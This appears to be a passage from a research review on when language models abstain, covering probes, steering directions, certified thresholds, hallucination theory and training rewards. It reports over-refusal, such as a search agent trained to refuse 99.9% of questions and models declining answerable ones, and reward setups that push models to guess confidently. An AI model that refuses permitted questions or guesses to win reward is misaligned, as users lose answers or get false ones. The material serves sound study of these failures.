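Probes trained on single questions failed more clearly on conversations. In another test, users revealed the details of a task one message at a time, and a probe had to detect when the model had enough information. The single-question probes scored between 0.20 and 0.55 in the middle and late layers of three of the four models tested. Even at their best layers, they classified the information as sufficient a turn or two too early in at least 74% of conversations. Probes trained on the conversations reached about 0.93, but a word classifier given only the user's messages reached 0.91.

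In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) applied a similar control to probes that predict whether a model is about to decline or make up an answer. Kazei compared each probe with the best of four classifiers that used only features of the prompt. The probe's accuracy was higher by 16.3 percentage points for Gemma 2 2B and 7.4 for Qwen3-1.7B, but only 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B, which was within the variation between test runs. For predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B's answers would be correct, the gain was 3 points or less. A probe can therefore have high accuracy while adding little to what can be predicted from the question's text.

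### Reasoning models that notice the flaw and continue

A reasoning model has more opportunity to detect a missing detail before it answers. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five such models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, unsolvable maths problems from SUM. The prompt told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. On the test set, R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave that reply to only 16.9% of the problems. It invented a solution to 27.8% and failed to reach a conclusion on the other 55.3%. In one example without a conclusion, a model wrote that the problem might lack sufficient information, then kept guessing about an operation the problem had not defined.

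The researchers trained probes on hidden activations from throughout the reasoning and averaged each probe's predictions up to a given point. Accuracy at recognising unsolvable problems rose as the reasoning went on and ended above 80% for most models.

By that stage, a model may have already written that the problem lacks information, so the probe could be detecting that text. But Kamiński and colleagues probed one of the same models, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, at the last token of the prompt and found an AUROC of 0.87 on SUM, so some of the signal is present before the model writes any reasoning.

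Liu and colleagues then used the probe to intervene. Whenever its estimate crossed a threshold at the end of a reasoning segment, the system inserted a warning about missing information, with instructions not to make unstated assumptions and to stop if any were needed. They combined this with an early exit from the reasoning. R1-Distill-Llama-8B's abstention rate on unsolvable problems rose from 16.9% to 60.9%, while its accuracy on solvable ones fell only from 62.0% to 60.9%. For Qwen3-14B, abstention rose from 54.2% to 78.2%, and accuracy fell from 66.6% to 65.0%.

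Much of the abstention depended on the inserted instruction. Without it, R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained only 26.1% of the time. A simpler trigger also did fairly well. When the system asked for interim answers and intervened whenever one was "I don't know", the same model abstained on 53.1% of unsolvable problems, though its accuracy on solvable ones fell to 58.1%. The probe's advantage was larger for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with 73.9% abstention compared with 41.6%.

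### Directions for different reasons to abstain

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared directions for ambiguity, limits of knowledge and safety. They computed each direction from 64 pairs of prompts that shared a template. One ambiguity pair consisted of a question about when the 2006 film *Casino Royale* came out and the same question without the year. For knowledge, they replaced the title of a real novel with an invented one, and for safety, they replaced a harmful task with a harmless one. Sharing a template keeps differences in style and source out of the direction. Directions computed from unmatched datasets had weaker effects.

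In Qwen3-4B, adding the ambiguity or knowledge direction in certain middle layers increased abstention on the matching kind of question, and subtracting it reduced abstention. Adding these directions also increased abstention on answerable questions, as Lavi and colleagues had found. Random directions had no systematic effect.

The three directions overlapped slightly. The most effective ones had cosine similarities between 0.09 and 0.19, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. For random vectors in this model, the similarity is typically within about 0.02 of zero. The overlap affected the model's answers. In one example, the model was asked who played Susie Trenton, a fictional name, in a film, and it said it could not recall such a character. After the researchers subtracted the safety direction, it named an actress as having played her.

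Ambiguity was the hardest of the three to detect. Itai and colleagues measured the distance between the two groups of hidden states relative to the spread within each group. This ratio peaked at 2.65 for safety and 1.15 for knowledge, but did not rise noticeably for ambiguity. Omitting "2006" leaves a question full of familiar words, whereas an invented title is unfamiliar, so the knowledge direction may track unfamiliar names more than answerability. The test questions were also constructed the same way as the pairs used to compute the directions, so nobody knows how well these directions work on naturally occurring questions.

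Kazei's steering results are another reason for caution. Pushing Qwen3-1.7B's hidden state towards refusal made every reply begin like a refusal, but only about a third ended as one. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its hidden state, produced refusals at the same rate, so in this model the direction mainly affected how a reply began.

### Choosing when to check a premise

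A probe can also select questions that need a different prompt. Wagner tested this on 240 CREPE questions, half of them with false presuppositions and none of them used to train the probe. He used a prompt that instructed the model to briefly point out any false presupposition instead of answering. The model received this prompt for every question, for a random 35%, or for the roughly 35% that the probe rated most likely to have a false presupposition. The other questions got an ordinary prompt.

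| Questions that got the premise-checking prompt | Llama-3.1-8B: false premises challenged | Llama-3.1-8B: sound premises challenged | Qwen2.5-7B: false premises challenged | Qwen2.5-7B: sound premises challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| Random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| 35% chosen by the probe | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

When the prompt was added to every question, Llama challenged most false premises but also more than half of the sound ones. For example, it objected that Neosporin, which is an antibiotic, is not one. Qwen challenged sound premises slightly more often than false ones. The prompt made both models object more often without making them much better at telling false premises from sound ones.

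The probe helped somewhat in distinguishing false premises from sound ones. Wagner describes it as roughly tripling the precision of the challenges, but the gain is smaller when calculated from the rates in the table. With equal numbers of sound and false premises, the share of Llama's challenges that were aimed at a false premise rose from 56% to 75%. If only a quarter of questions had a false premise, as in CREPE as a whole, the share would rise from 30% to 50%, and 58% of false premises would go unchallenged.

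A justified challenge can also contain a wrong correction. Wagner automatically checked Llama's explicit challenges against CREPE's own corrections, and only 53% passed. Some of the rest were probably acceptable paraphrases that the check wrongly rejected.

### Two thresholds with separate error budgets

Wagner's other use of the probe keeps the confidence threshold and adds one for answerability, so the system releases an answer only if both scores are high enough. In the earlier table of eight invented examples, a confidence threshold of 0.70 released all four correct answers, along with the answers about the literature prize and the dog. Low answerability scores for those two questions would block those two answers without a higher confidence threshold.

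The rule has two error budgets. One limits the share of unanswerable questions that the system answers, and the other limits the share of wrong answers to answerable questions that it releases. Wagner set these at 15% and 50% and used SelfAware questions in four steps:

1. Divide the labelled questions into three parts, for tuning, certification and testing.
2. On the tuning part, train the two scores and choose the pair of thresholds that releases the most correct answers while keeping both error rates within budget.
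3. Fix the thresholds and count the errors on the certification part. For each error rate, calculate an upper bound that holds with 95% confidence. If both bounds are within budget, the rule is certified, with at least 90% confidence in the two bounds together.
4. Measure on the test part how many correct answers the rule releases.

The bounds allow for small samples. If a rule releases no answers to n unanswerable questions, the upper bound on its error rate is:

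1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 41 questions, that is 7%. Three of the 18 wrong answers were released, an observed rate of 17% with an upper bound of 38%.

These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first two columns of figures come from the certification part and the last from the test part.

| Rule | Unanswerable questions answered | Wrong answers released | Correct answers released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 0 of 41 | 1 of 18 | 5 of 16 (0.31) |
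| Answerability only | 0 of 41 | 2 of 18 | 7 of 16 (0.44) |
| Two thresholds | 0 of 41 | 3 of 18 | 12 of 16 (0.75) |
| Learned combination | 0 of 41 | 3 of 18 | 13 of 16 (0.81) |

All four rules passed certification for this model. A confidence threshold strict enough to exclude the unanswerable questions also withheld 11 of the 16 correct answers. The learned combination, which merges both scores into a single number, released one more correct answer than the two thresholds did. Wagner still argues for separate thresholds because they let a developer see which score caused a refusal and report each kind of risk separately.

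The test contains only 16 correct answers, so the comparison is very imprecise. Wagner repeated the procedure with 100 random divisions of the data. The two-threshold rule passed certification in 68 of them, and its average coverage of correct answers was 0.59, well below the main reported result of 0.75. He reports no such averages for the other rules, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

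Results also varied between the five models. The two-threshold rule passed only for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, and the learned combination passed for Llama and Gemma 2 2B. For Qwen2.5-14B, the two-threshold rule released 47% of correct answers. Wagner writes that it was the only rule certified for that model, but his table also lists the answerability threshold as certified, releasing 35%.

A 50% budget for wrong answers is lenient. Llama got 58% of the answerable questions wrong, so at the rates in the table, nearly a quarter of the answers the two-threshold rule releases would be wrong. No model passed with a tighter budget.

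SelfAware is also easier than CREPE. On CREPE, Wagner used the answerability threshold alone to keep the share of false-premise questions answered below 15%. The four models that passed certification then answered only 9% to 25% of the sound test questions. A probe with an AUROC of around 0.7 can filter out most false premises, but few developers would want to use it if it also rejects most sound questions.

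### Adding a correctness probe to entropy

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, also combined two signals, but both were meant to predict whether an answer was wrong. One was a measure of uncertainty, such as semantic entropy. The other was a probe that reads the hidden state of the prompt and predicts whether the model will answer correctly. A small logistic regression merged them into one risk score. (Combining perplexity with distance had helped in a similar way with summaries.)

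They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on general and medical questions. On TriviaQA, neither signal was best for every model.

| AUROC for wrong answers on TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

The probe was most useful when semantic entropy could not separate right answers from wrong ones. Many of Qwen's answers had a semantic entropy of 0 because every sample agreed, and some of those answers were wrong. The probe's risk estimates for these answers varied and were often higher for the wrong ones.

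A good AUROC did not guarantee that a system could meet a strict error target. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, entropy-based thresholds for Ministral could not bring the error rate below 15% without withholding nearly every answer. Confident errors remained however strict the threshold was. Adding the probe made lower error rates achievable, and the error rate on new questions then stayed closer to the target.

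The improvement held for most pairings of entropy measure and dataset. The main exception was semantic entropy on MedicalQA, the hardest dataset, where the probe did not reliably bring error rates closer to their targets. Phillips and colleagues suggest that a correctness probe is harder to calibrate when a model gets most questions wrong. They also fitted the regression on the same data as the probe, which makes the combination of entropy and probe look slightly better than it is.

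All of these questions had reference answers, so the study shows that a probe can find confident wrong answers, but not that the same score would detect a false premise. Wagner's results suggest that detecting false premises would need a separate probe, because his answerability scores were almost the same for right and wrong answers to answerable questions, even when he left all the wrong answers out of the probe's training data.

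### What probes require in practice

A probe and its abstention threshold both need labelled examples that resemble the questions they will be used on. Kamiński and colleagues trained probes on some kinds of unanswerable question, then used the probes to decide when to abstain on another kind. They examined the threshold's effect for two of the four models and found that it triggered abstention on 94% to 99% of the maths problems, half of which had answers, and on none of the SQuAD 2.0 questions.

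Across all four models, these probes raised the share of questions handled correctly from 32–43% to 52–61%. A one-line instruction to abstain when necessary did better, at 58–66%, and needed no labelled examples. The probes still ranked questions better than chance within nearly every dataset, so misplaced thresholds caused much of the loss.

In conversations, better detection of missing details would not have helped much. When a probe decided that the model should ask for a missing detail, it was right 74% to 88% of the time, compared with 54% to 58% for random timing. Yet the share of tasks completed correctly rose significantly in only two of the four models and fell in one. Using the true labels instead of the probe would have raised that share by at most 8 percentage points. Kamiński and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to how the models used the details they received.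 A prompt that restated all the user's messages before the final answer did better than the probe for two of the models.

Developers also need access to the hidden states, which in practice means running an open-weight model. Without that access, they can ask the model whether it can answer a question, but how well this works varies by model. On SelfAware, this method detected unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.88 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.59 to 0.66 for the three Qwen models Wagner tested.

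None of these studies probed a model with more than 31 billion parameters, and Kamiński and colleagues tested their abstention system only on models with 8 to 12 billion. Wagner found that larger models' hidden states predicted correctness better. The AUROC was 0.59 to 0.64 for his two smallest models and 0.80 to 0.88 for the other three. But on CREPE, the probe's score for false premises hardly changed with model size.

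## When does the failure produce confident hallucinations?

When a model misses the flaw in a question, it may give a confident false answer if a familiar name or phrase suggests a single reply. Without such a cue, it has to guess among many replies, and a confidence threshold can usually filter out the guess.

### From a classification error to a false statement

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a well-calibrated model that cannot recognise valid statements must also generate false ones. They define a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid replies from the training distribution, and the other half are random picks from all the plausible wrong replies. The model's own probabilities serve as the classifier. A reply counts as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible wrong replies. The error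 rate on this test sets a minimum for the model's rate of false statements:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − max|V| / min|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model's reply is false.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the threshold misclassifies.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and wrong replies to a prompt. The bound uses the largest |V| and the smallest |E| across all prompts, and the threshold uses the same |E|.
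- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to replies above the threshold and the total probability of those same replies in the training data.

When a user asks a model for someone's birthday as a day and month, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.005. If the threshold misclassifies 20% of test items and δ is 0.02, at least 0.40 − 0.005 − 0.02, or about 37%, of the model's replies must be false.

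An extreme case shows where the bound comes from. Suppose the training data always give a date, but the model has learned nothing about this person and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies all the valid items, which are half the test. No reply is above the threshold, so δ is 0, and the bound is 1 − 0.005, or 99.5%. The true error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

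This model almost always states falsehoods, but never confidently. It gives each date a probability of 0.3%, so it would abstain under any sensible confidence threshold. If the model instead gave one particular wrong date with certainty, all its answers would be false and δ would be 1, because the model would put all its probability on a reply that never occurs in the training data. The bound would then be negative and guarantee nothing. The theorem explains why a calibrated model makes false statements, but not why some of them are confident. A small δ doesn't rule out confident errors either, because δ covers all prompts together, and overconfidence on some can cancel out underconfidence on others.

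How often the model makes such guesses depends on how many facts it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound is lower by (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, which is 12 percentage points for a million examples but only 1.5 for a hundred million. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and the newer paper extends it to models that receive prompts and can reply "I don't know".

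The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors and that users' prompts follow the same distribution as the training prompts. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the data are messier. They also expect δ to be small only in base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained to act as assistants. If scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve a base model's predictions, its training should already have made that change. Later training can undo this calibration, as it did with GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala blames training that penalises "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer.

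The theory of Kalai and colleagues applies better to some near-distribution questions than to others. It excludes errors that depend on what the user had in mind, such as whether a question about phones meant mobiles or landlines, so it does not cover many underspecified questions. Questions with false premises fit formally. If a question asks for the year of an event that never happened, for example, a correction can count as a valid reply and every year as an error. But the proof then assumes that the model was trained on valid replies to similar questions, which may be unrealistic if corrections are rare in its training data.

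### A familiar name can set off an answer

Interpretability research, the study of computations inside a network, suggests where some confident errors come from. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They excluded the rest. They then used a sparse autoencoder to examine the hidden state at the end of each name. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands.

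Some features were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. The best of them distinguished known from unknown names across all four types of name. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-name feature was active for "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". Each is one small change away from a familiar name, so the hidden state can reflect a near-distribution change when that change is within a name.

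To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat models 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of them, and removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline far fewer. Strengthening the known-name feature changed the refusal rate only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, so the model may behave differently under normal conditions.

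Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, seems to have a related mechanism that makes it decline by default. Features that promote refusal are active for any chat prompt, and features for familiar people or topics suppress them. When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model declined to answer because the unfamiliar name did not suppress the refusal. When researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model named an apparently random sport. However, activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline a question about Michael Jordan. The interventions also required activations well above normal levels, so the features probably explain only part of the behaviour.

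The same mechanism can produce a hallucination when the model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact, though the evidence here is a single case. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the features that suppress refusals were weakly active, and turning them down far enough made the model decline to answer. With a less famous researcher, it declined without any intervention.

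If familiarity with a name suppresses refusal, models should be especially likely to answer questions with false premises about famous people such as Marie Curie. None of these experiments tested that prediction, but it fits Wagner's results for Gemma 2 2B, whose confidence distinguished invented countries from famous ones but hardly changed when CREPE questions contained false presuppositions. Wagner suggested that the model recognises invented names as unfamiliar. The features Ferrando and colleagues found make this more plausible, although their experiments measured refusals, not confidence.

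### Certain and wrong despite having the answer

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it usually gets right. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman et al., 2025) sorts hallucinations by whether the model has the correct answer and whether it is certain of the wrong one.

| | Low certainty | High certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model lacks the answer | A guess at an obscure person's birthday | A misconception that the training data repeat |
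| Model has the answer | A hesitant slip on a fact it can recall | A firm wrong answer to a question it usually gets right |

A confidence threshold can catch the errors in the left column but not those in the right. How to fix an error depends more on whether the model has the answer. A better prompt may be enough if it does, but otherwise the model needs new information.

To test for knowledge, Simhi and colleagues asked each question six times, taking the most probable answer once and sampling the other five. They counted a model as having the knowledge if all six answers matched the reference, and as lacking it if none did. Llama-3.1-8B had the knowledge for 66% of TriviaQA questions and 31% of Natural Questions. Fewer than 6% of questions had some matching answers but not all six.

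They then repeated the questions that each model knew, with different instructions and one worked example instead of three. Between 3% and 14% of the answers were now wrong. For example, Llama had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses.

To check the knowledge test, the researchers steered the models' hidden states towards those that accompany correct answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of errors on questions a model had known, but only 5% to 7% of errors on questions it had not. The difference supports the test, but steering left most errors in both groups uncorrected, so it can't confirm what a model knew in an individual case.

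The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. Depending on the model, dataset and measure, between 9% and 43% of errors on known questions came with high certainty.

Those are percentages of the errors on questions a model knew, and such errors are fairly rare. Under the most realistic prompts, for instance, Mistral-7B gave wrong answers to about 9% of the Natural Questions items it knew. By token probability, it was certain about roughly 40% of those errors, so confident errors affected about 4% of the questions it knew. The same calculation gives about 1% on TriviaQA.

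"High certainty" also depends on where the threshold is set. The researchers chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones in an equal mixture of the two. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study that used the same method with less natural prompts, put the share of confident errors at 10% to 40%. In one of its tests, the threshold for Mistral was a probability of 0.5, so a stricter system would have withheld some of the "certain" errors.

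A stricter threshold helps less with chat models. In that test, the base model assigned a probability of at least 0.5 to about 20% of its wrong answers, while the instruction-tuned version assigned at least 0.9 to about 20% of its own. The larger Gemma 2 27B was at least as confident in its wrong answers as the 9B version.

Many of these errors recur under different prompts, so random variation does not explain them. When the researchers measured certainty by token probability on Natural Questions, the sets of confident errors from two kinds of prompt overlapped by an average of 26% to 41%. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by 5% to 14%.

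Methods that abstain on low certainty did well on hallucinations overall but much worse on these errors, which is unsurprising because the researchers selected them for high certainty. Prompting methods, such as asking the model to reflect on its answer, did worst. A probe on the hidden states was more consistent, and training it on a larger share of confident errors improved on existing methods by 1% to 5%. All the questions had correct answers, so these results concern correctness. Changing only the instructions could turn a right answer into a confident wrong one.

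### Errors that survive rewording

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use a much looser test of knowledge. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, then repeated them with up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five ways of choosing the next token. They divide wrong answers into three groups:

- An error is recoverable if at least one variant of the question gets the right answer.
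- It counts as expressed uncertainty if no variant gets the right answer but at least one gets a reply such as "I don't know".
- It is persistent if every variant gets a wrong answer with no expression of doubt.

Kim and colleagues call persistent errors "confabulations", whereas Farquhar and colleagues used that word for wrong answers that change from run to run. Persistent errors can also change from run to run, as long as every answer is wrong, so semantic entropy can detect some of them.

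The table shows how common each group was and how often seven uncertainty-based detectors missed it. The detectors saw only the original question. One condition used only instructions that asked for an answer alone, and the other added an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know".

| | Share of errors, answer only | Missed by detectors | Share of errors, "I don't know" invited | Missed by detectors |
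|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 36% | 34.2% | 4% | 50.4% |
| Recoverable | 62% | 35.6% | 64% | 35.9% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 22.9% | 32% | 30.8% |

The invitation moved most persistent errors into the uncertain group. The few that remained were the hardest to detect. The detectors missed half of them on average, though this varied widely between detectors. But these errors were so rare that they made up little of what the detectors missed. Multiplying each type's share of all errors by its miss rate gives about 2% of all errors for undetected persistent errors and about 23% for undetected recoverable ones.

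Both labels have loose criteria. An error counts as recoverable if the model answers any variant correctly, and some of those correct answers may be lucky guesses. If each of 30 attempts had an independent 5% chance of being right by luck, the model would answer 79% of such questions correctly at least once. One "I don't know" in any variant counts as expressed uncertainty, so the model may still have answered the original question without any sign of doubt.

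Methods that rely on uncertain wording in a reply were best at flagging expressed uncertainty and worst at flagging persistent errors, which contain no such wording. Methods that read internal states detected persistent errors better than recoverable ones, which agrees with the evidence from probes. Only two of the methods relied on wording, so that comparison is tentative.

The groups also needed different corrections. The uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they flagged, but only 2% to 4% of the persistent ones. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of persistent errors.

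### Answering a neighbouring question

A model may also be confident because it is answering a slightly different question. *Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) proposes this as a general explanation for failures to abstain. It suggests that the model first turns the user's question q into its own interpretation q*, then generates an answer from p(y | q*). For the question about Curie's literature prize, q* might be "When did Marie Curie win her second Nobel Prize?", to which 1911 is the right answer. High confidence would be appropriate for q*, but it would not be evidence about the original question.

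Their method, trace inversion, tests for such a substitution in four steps:

1. The model answers the question with step-by-step reasoning.
2. The same model receives only the reasoning and reconstructs the question that it seems to answer.
3. Three checks compare the reconstruction with the original. One measures the similarity of the two questions' sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). Another asks the model whether they have the same framing, intent and context. The third uses Granite Guardian, a model for detecting unsupported text, to decide whether the original supports the reconstruction.
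4. If most of the checks find a mismatch, the system abstains.

In one example, a grandson and grandfather were trying to book a cab with a phone app. The question asks which of them was uncomfortable using the phone, but the text doesn't say. The method reconstructed a question from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning about who was *more likely* to be uncomfortable. The model had replaced a question about two particular people with one it could answer using a stereotype. The embeddings were too similar to reveal the change, but Granite Guardian detected it.

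Gourabathina and colleagues tested four models on nine datasets, three of which include unanswerable questions. They measured how often the system decided correctly, either by abstaining when the model's answer would have been wrong or by answering when it would have been right. These are the averages across the four models on those three datasets.

| Dataset | Token probability | Trace inversion |
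|---|---|---|
| UMWP (maths problems) | 54.4% | 78.4% |
| QuAIL (reading comprehension) | 38.2% | 66.6% |
| BBQ (questions that invite stereotypes) | 43.1% | 64.5% |

The token-probability figures are poor evidence against likelihood as a measure of confidence, because the paper defines the score oddly. At each position in the answer, it averages the log-probabilities of the five most probable tokens, not just the token in the answer. If the top token has a probability of 0.96 and the next four have 0.01 each, the average is −3.7. If all five have 0.2, it is −1.6. The score is lower when the model is more certain, so a rule that withholds answers with low scores would tend to withhold the confident ones.

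The results suggest that the software may have used this formula. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the token-probability rule made the right decision on only 30.3% of QuAIL questions. Reversing every decision would have given 69.7%, slightly better than trace inversion's 69.4%.

Trace inversion also beat four other methods that do not depend on this formula, including stated confidence and asking the model to check its answer. Across all nine datasets, it made the right decision 73.2% of the time, compared with 57.6% for the best of those methods. It scored 3 to 7 percentage points lower on the datasets with unanswerable questions than on the others, while the existing methods scored 14 to 20 points lower on average.

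Trace inversion may not work for the proposed reason. It also did well on MMLU, where every question has an answer and a model can understand a question but still get it wrong. A mismatch might therefore reflect confused or incomplete reasoning in general, rather than the model answering a different question.

None of the nine datasets focuses on false premises, which could be the hardest case for this method. Suppose a question asks when Curie won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model's reasoning starts by stating that she won it in 1911. The reconstructed question will then probably ask when she won that prize. Because this matches the original question, the system would release the answer.

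## Can training teach abstention on questions that look answerable?

Training can make a model decline many more unanswerable questions, sometimes including kinds absent from its training data. But it often also makes the model decline questions it could have answered. Trained models still catch false premises less often than they catch questions about invented things.

### Scale and reasoning in AbstentionBench

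*AbstentionBench* (June 2025) is the usual starting point. Kirichenko and colleagues kept 17 of the 82 datasets they reviewed and made three more, for a total of over 35,000 unanswerable questions. These include questions that are unclear, lack details, rest on false premises or ask for opinions, and questions whose answers are unknown or out of date.

The three new datasets contain twins of maths and science problems, made by deleting everything before the final question. For example, if the original problem is "A baker made 48 rolls and sold 15. How many rolls are left?", its twin is just "How many rolls are left?" The final question is unchanged, so a model can go wrong by making up the missing numbers.

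The main measure was recall, here the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. A small language model judged the replies and was correct on about 88% of a hand-labelled sample, so small differences in recall mean little.

All the models date from 2024 and early 2025. Their recall was almost perfect on one set of well-known unknowns and close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Average recall barely changed between the 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. More accurate models abstained more often on the twins of grade-school maths problems, but less often on questions whose answers had changed since training.

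Reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average when Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the chat models they came from. Abstention fell even in maths and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets. When s1.1 had more tokens to reason with, its accuracy rose and its abstention stayed flat or fell. The models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer.

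Both reasoning models learned by imitating another model's reasoning, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of rewards. Tülu 3 is better evidence because its developers published a copy of the model after each stage of training. Training on example replies and then on preferences improved recall on most kinds of question, but not on those with missing context. The last stage, which rewarded answers that software could check, reduced recall.

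Newer open models have the same weakness. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models from six families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1, using a prompt that warned that information might be missing. Every reasoning model was worse at abstaining than at answering, whereas the ordinary chat versions of the same models were generally better at abstaining than at answering.

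The reward stage alone may do less damage than the 24% suggests. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured abstention on AbstentionBench before and after rewarding models for correct maths answers. F1 fell by 1.2 to 2.6 points in three Qwen3 models, but by 14.9 in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. They also found that increasing model size from 4 to 32 billion parameters helped little, though they suspect this is partly because some of the benchmark's questions are mislabelled.

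### Why a reward for correct answers favours guessing

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to each question, and training makes the high-reward replies more likely. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. If the model has a 10% chance of being right, it gets 0.1 on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". Guessing therefore gets a higher average reward whenever the model has any chance of being right.

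Now suppose that "I don't know" earns a fixed amount c. As with I-CALM's payoffs, the model should answer only if its chance of being right, p, is above a threshold, which here is c. With c at 0.4, it should decline the question it has a 10% chance of getting right and attempt one where its chance is 70%. Announcing such payoffs in a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, but training on them does.

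No direct answer to a false-premise question can be right, so p is zero and any positive c favours a correction or an "I don't know". But the model learns this only if its training includes such questions. If it trains only on answerable maths, it has to generalise from problems it tends to get wrong to questions that have no answer. A difficult integral and a question about Marie Curie's literature prize may have little in common to the model, since the second looks easy.

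Rewarding refusals can also make a model refuse far too often. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tested this on a search agent, a model that looks things up before answering. In one setup, a reward of just 0.05 for refusing led the agent to refuse 99.9% of questions. This may be because its early attempts rarely succeeded, so even a tiny guaranteed reward was worth more than trying.

Changing the training data instead of the reward was no more reliable. After fine-tuning on example refusals, the agent refused only 10% to 13% of questions. Adding unanswerable questions to reinforcement learning produced a 52.2% refusal rate in one case and an agent that ignored unanswerable questions in another.

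### Keeping a model from declining everything

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, explain why a model that has started declining everything gets stuck. Let p_S, p_F and p_E be the probabilities that the model succeeds, falls back on "I don't know", and makes an error. The usual method maximises the expected reward:

p_S + c × p_F

Once p_F is close to 1, the model hardly ever attempts an answer, so training has few successes to reinforce. Their method, GracefulRL, keeps the same order of preference but maximises a different quantity:

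(1 − c) log p_S + c log(1 − p_E)

The logarithm of p_S falls steeply as success becomes rare, so training strongly pushes the model back towards trying. Suppose the three probabilities come from a softmax over three logits, the model succeeds 1% of the time, declines 98% and errs 1%, and c is 0.4. Under the usual method, the slope with respect to the success logit is p_S × (1 − p_S − c × p_F), or about 0.006. Under the new method, it is about 0.59, a hundred times larger.

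This has a drawback in principle. If the model's chance p of solving a problem is below c and cannot be improved, the new objective is highest when the model attempts the problem with probability (1 − c)/(1 − p). With c at 0.8 and p at 0.1, that is 22% of the time, although never attempting it would give the highest expected payoff.

Arora and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on a set of answerable maths problems. Each prompt ended with an instruction matching one of five values of c, ranging from always attempting an answer (c = 0) to avoiding guesses (c = 0.8). At c = 0.4, the usual method taught the smaller model to abstain on every training problem. With GracefulRL, it solved 21% and abstained on 58%.

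The clearest result is on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. When told to always attempt an answer, the 4B model was wrong on 79.1% of problems, so it solved at most 20.9%. When told to avoid guessing, it was wrong on only 8.9% and solved 3.1 percentage points fewer. It must therefore have declined at least 73% of the problems, including at least one in seven of those it would otherwise have solved. For anyone who has to check the answers, the drop in errors is worth the lost solutions. However, all these problems have solutions, so the result doesn't show whether the model would decline questions that have none.

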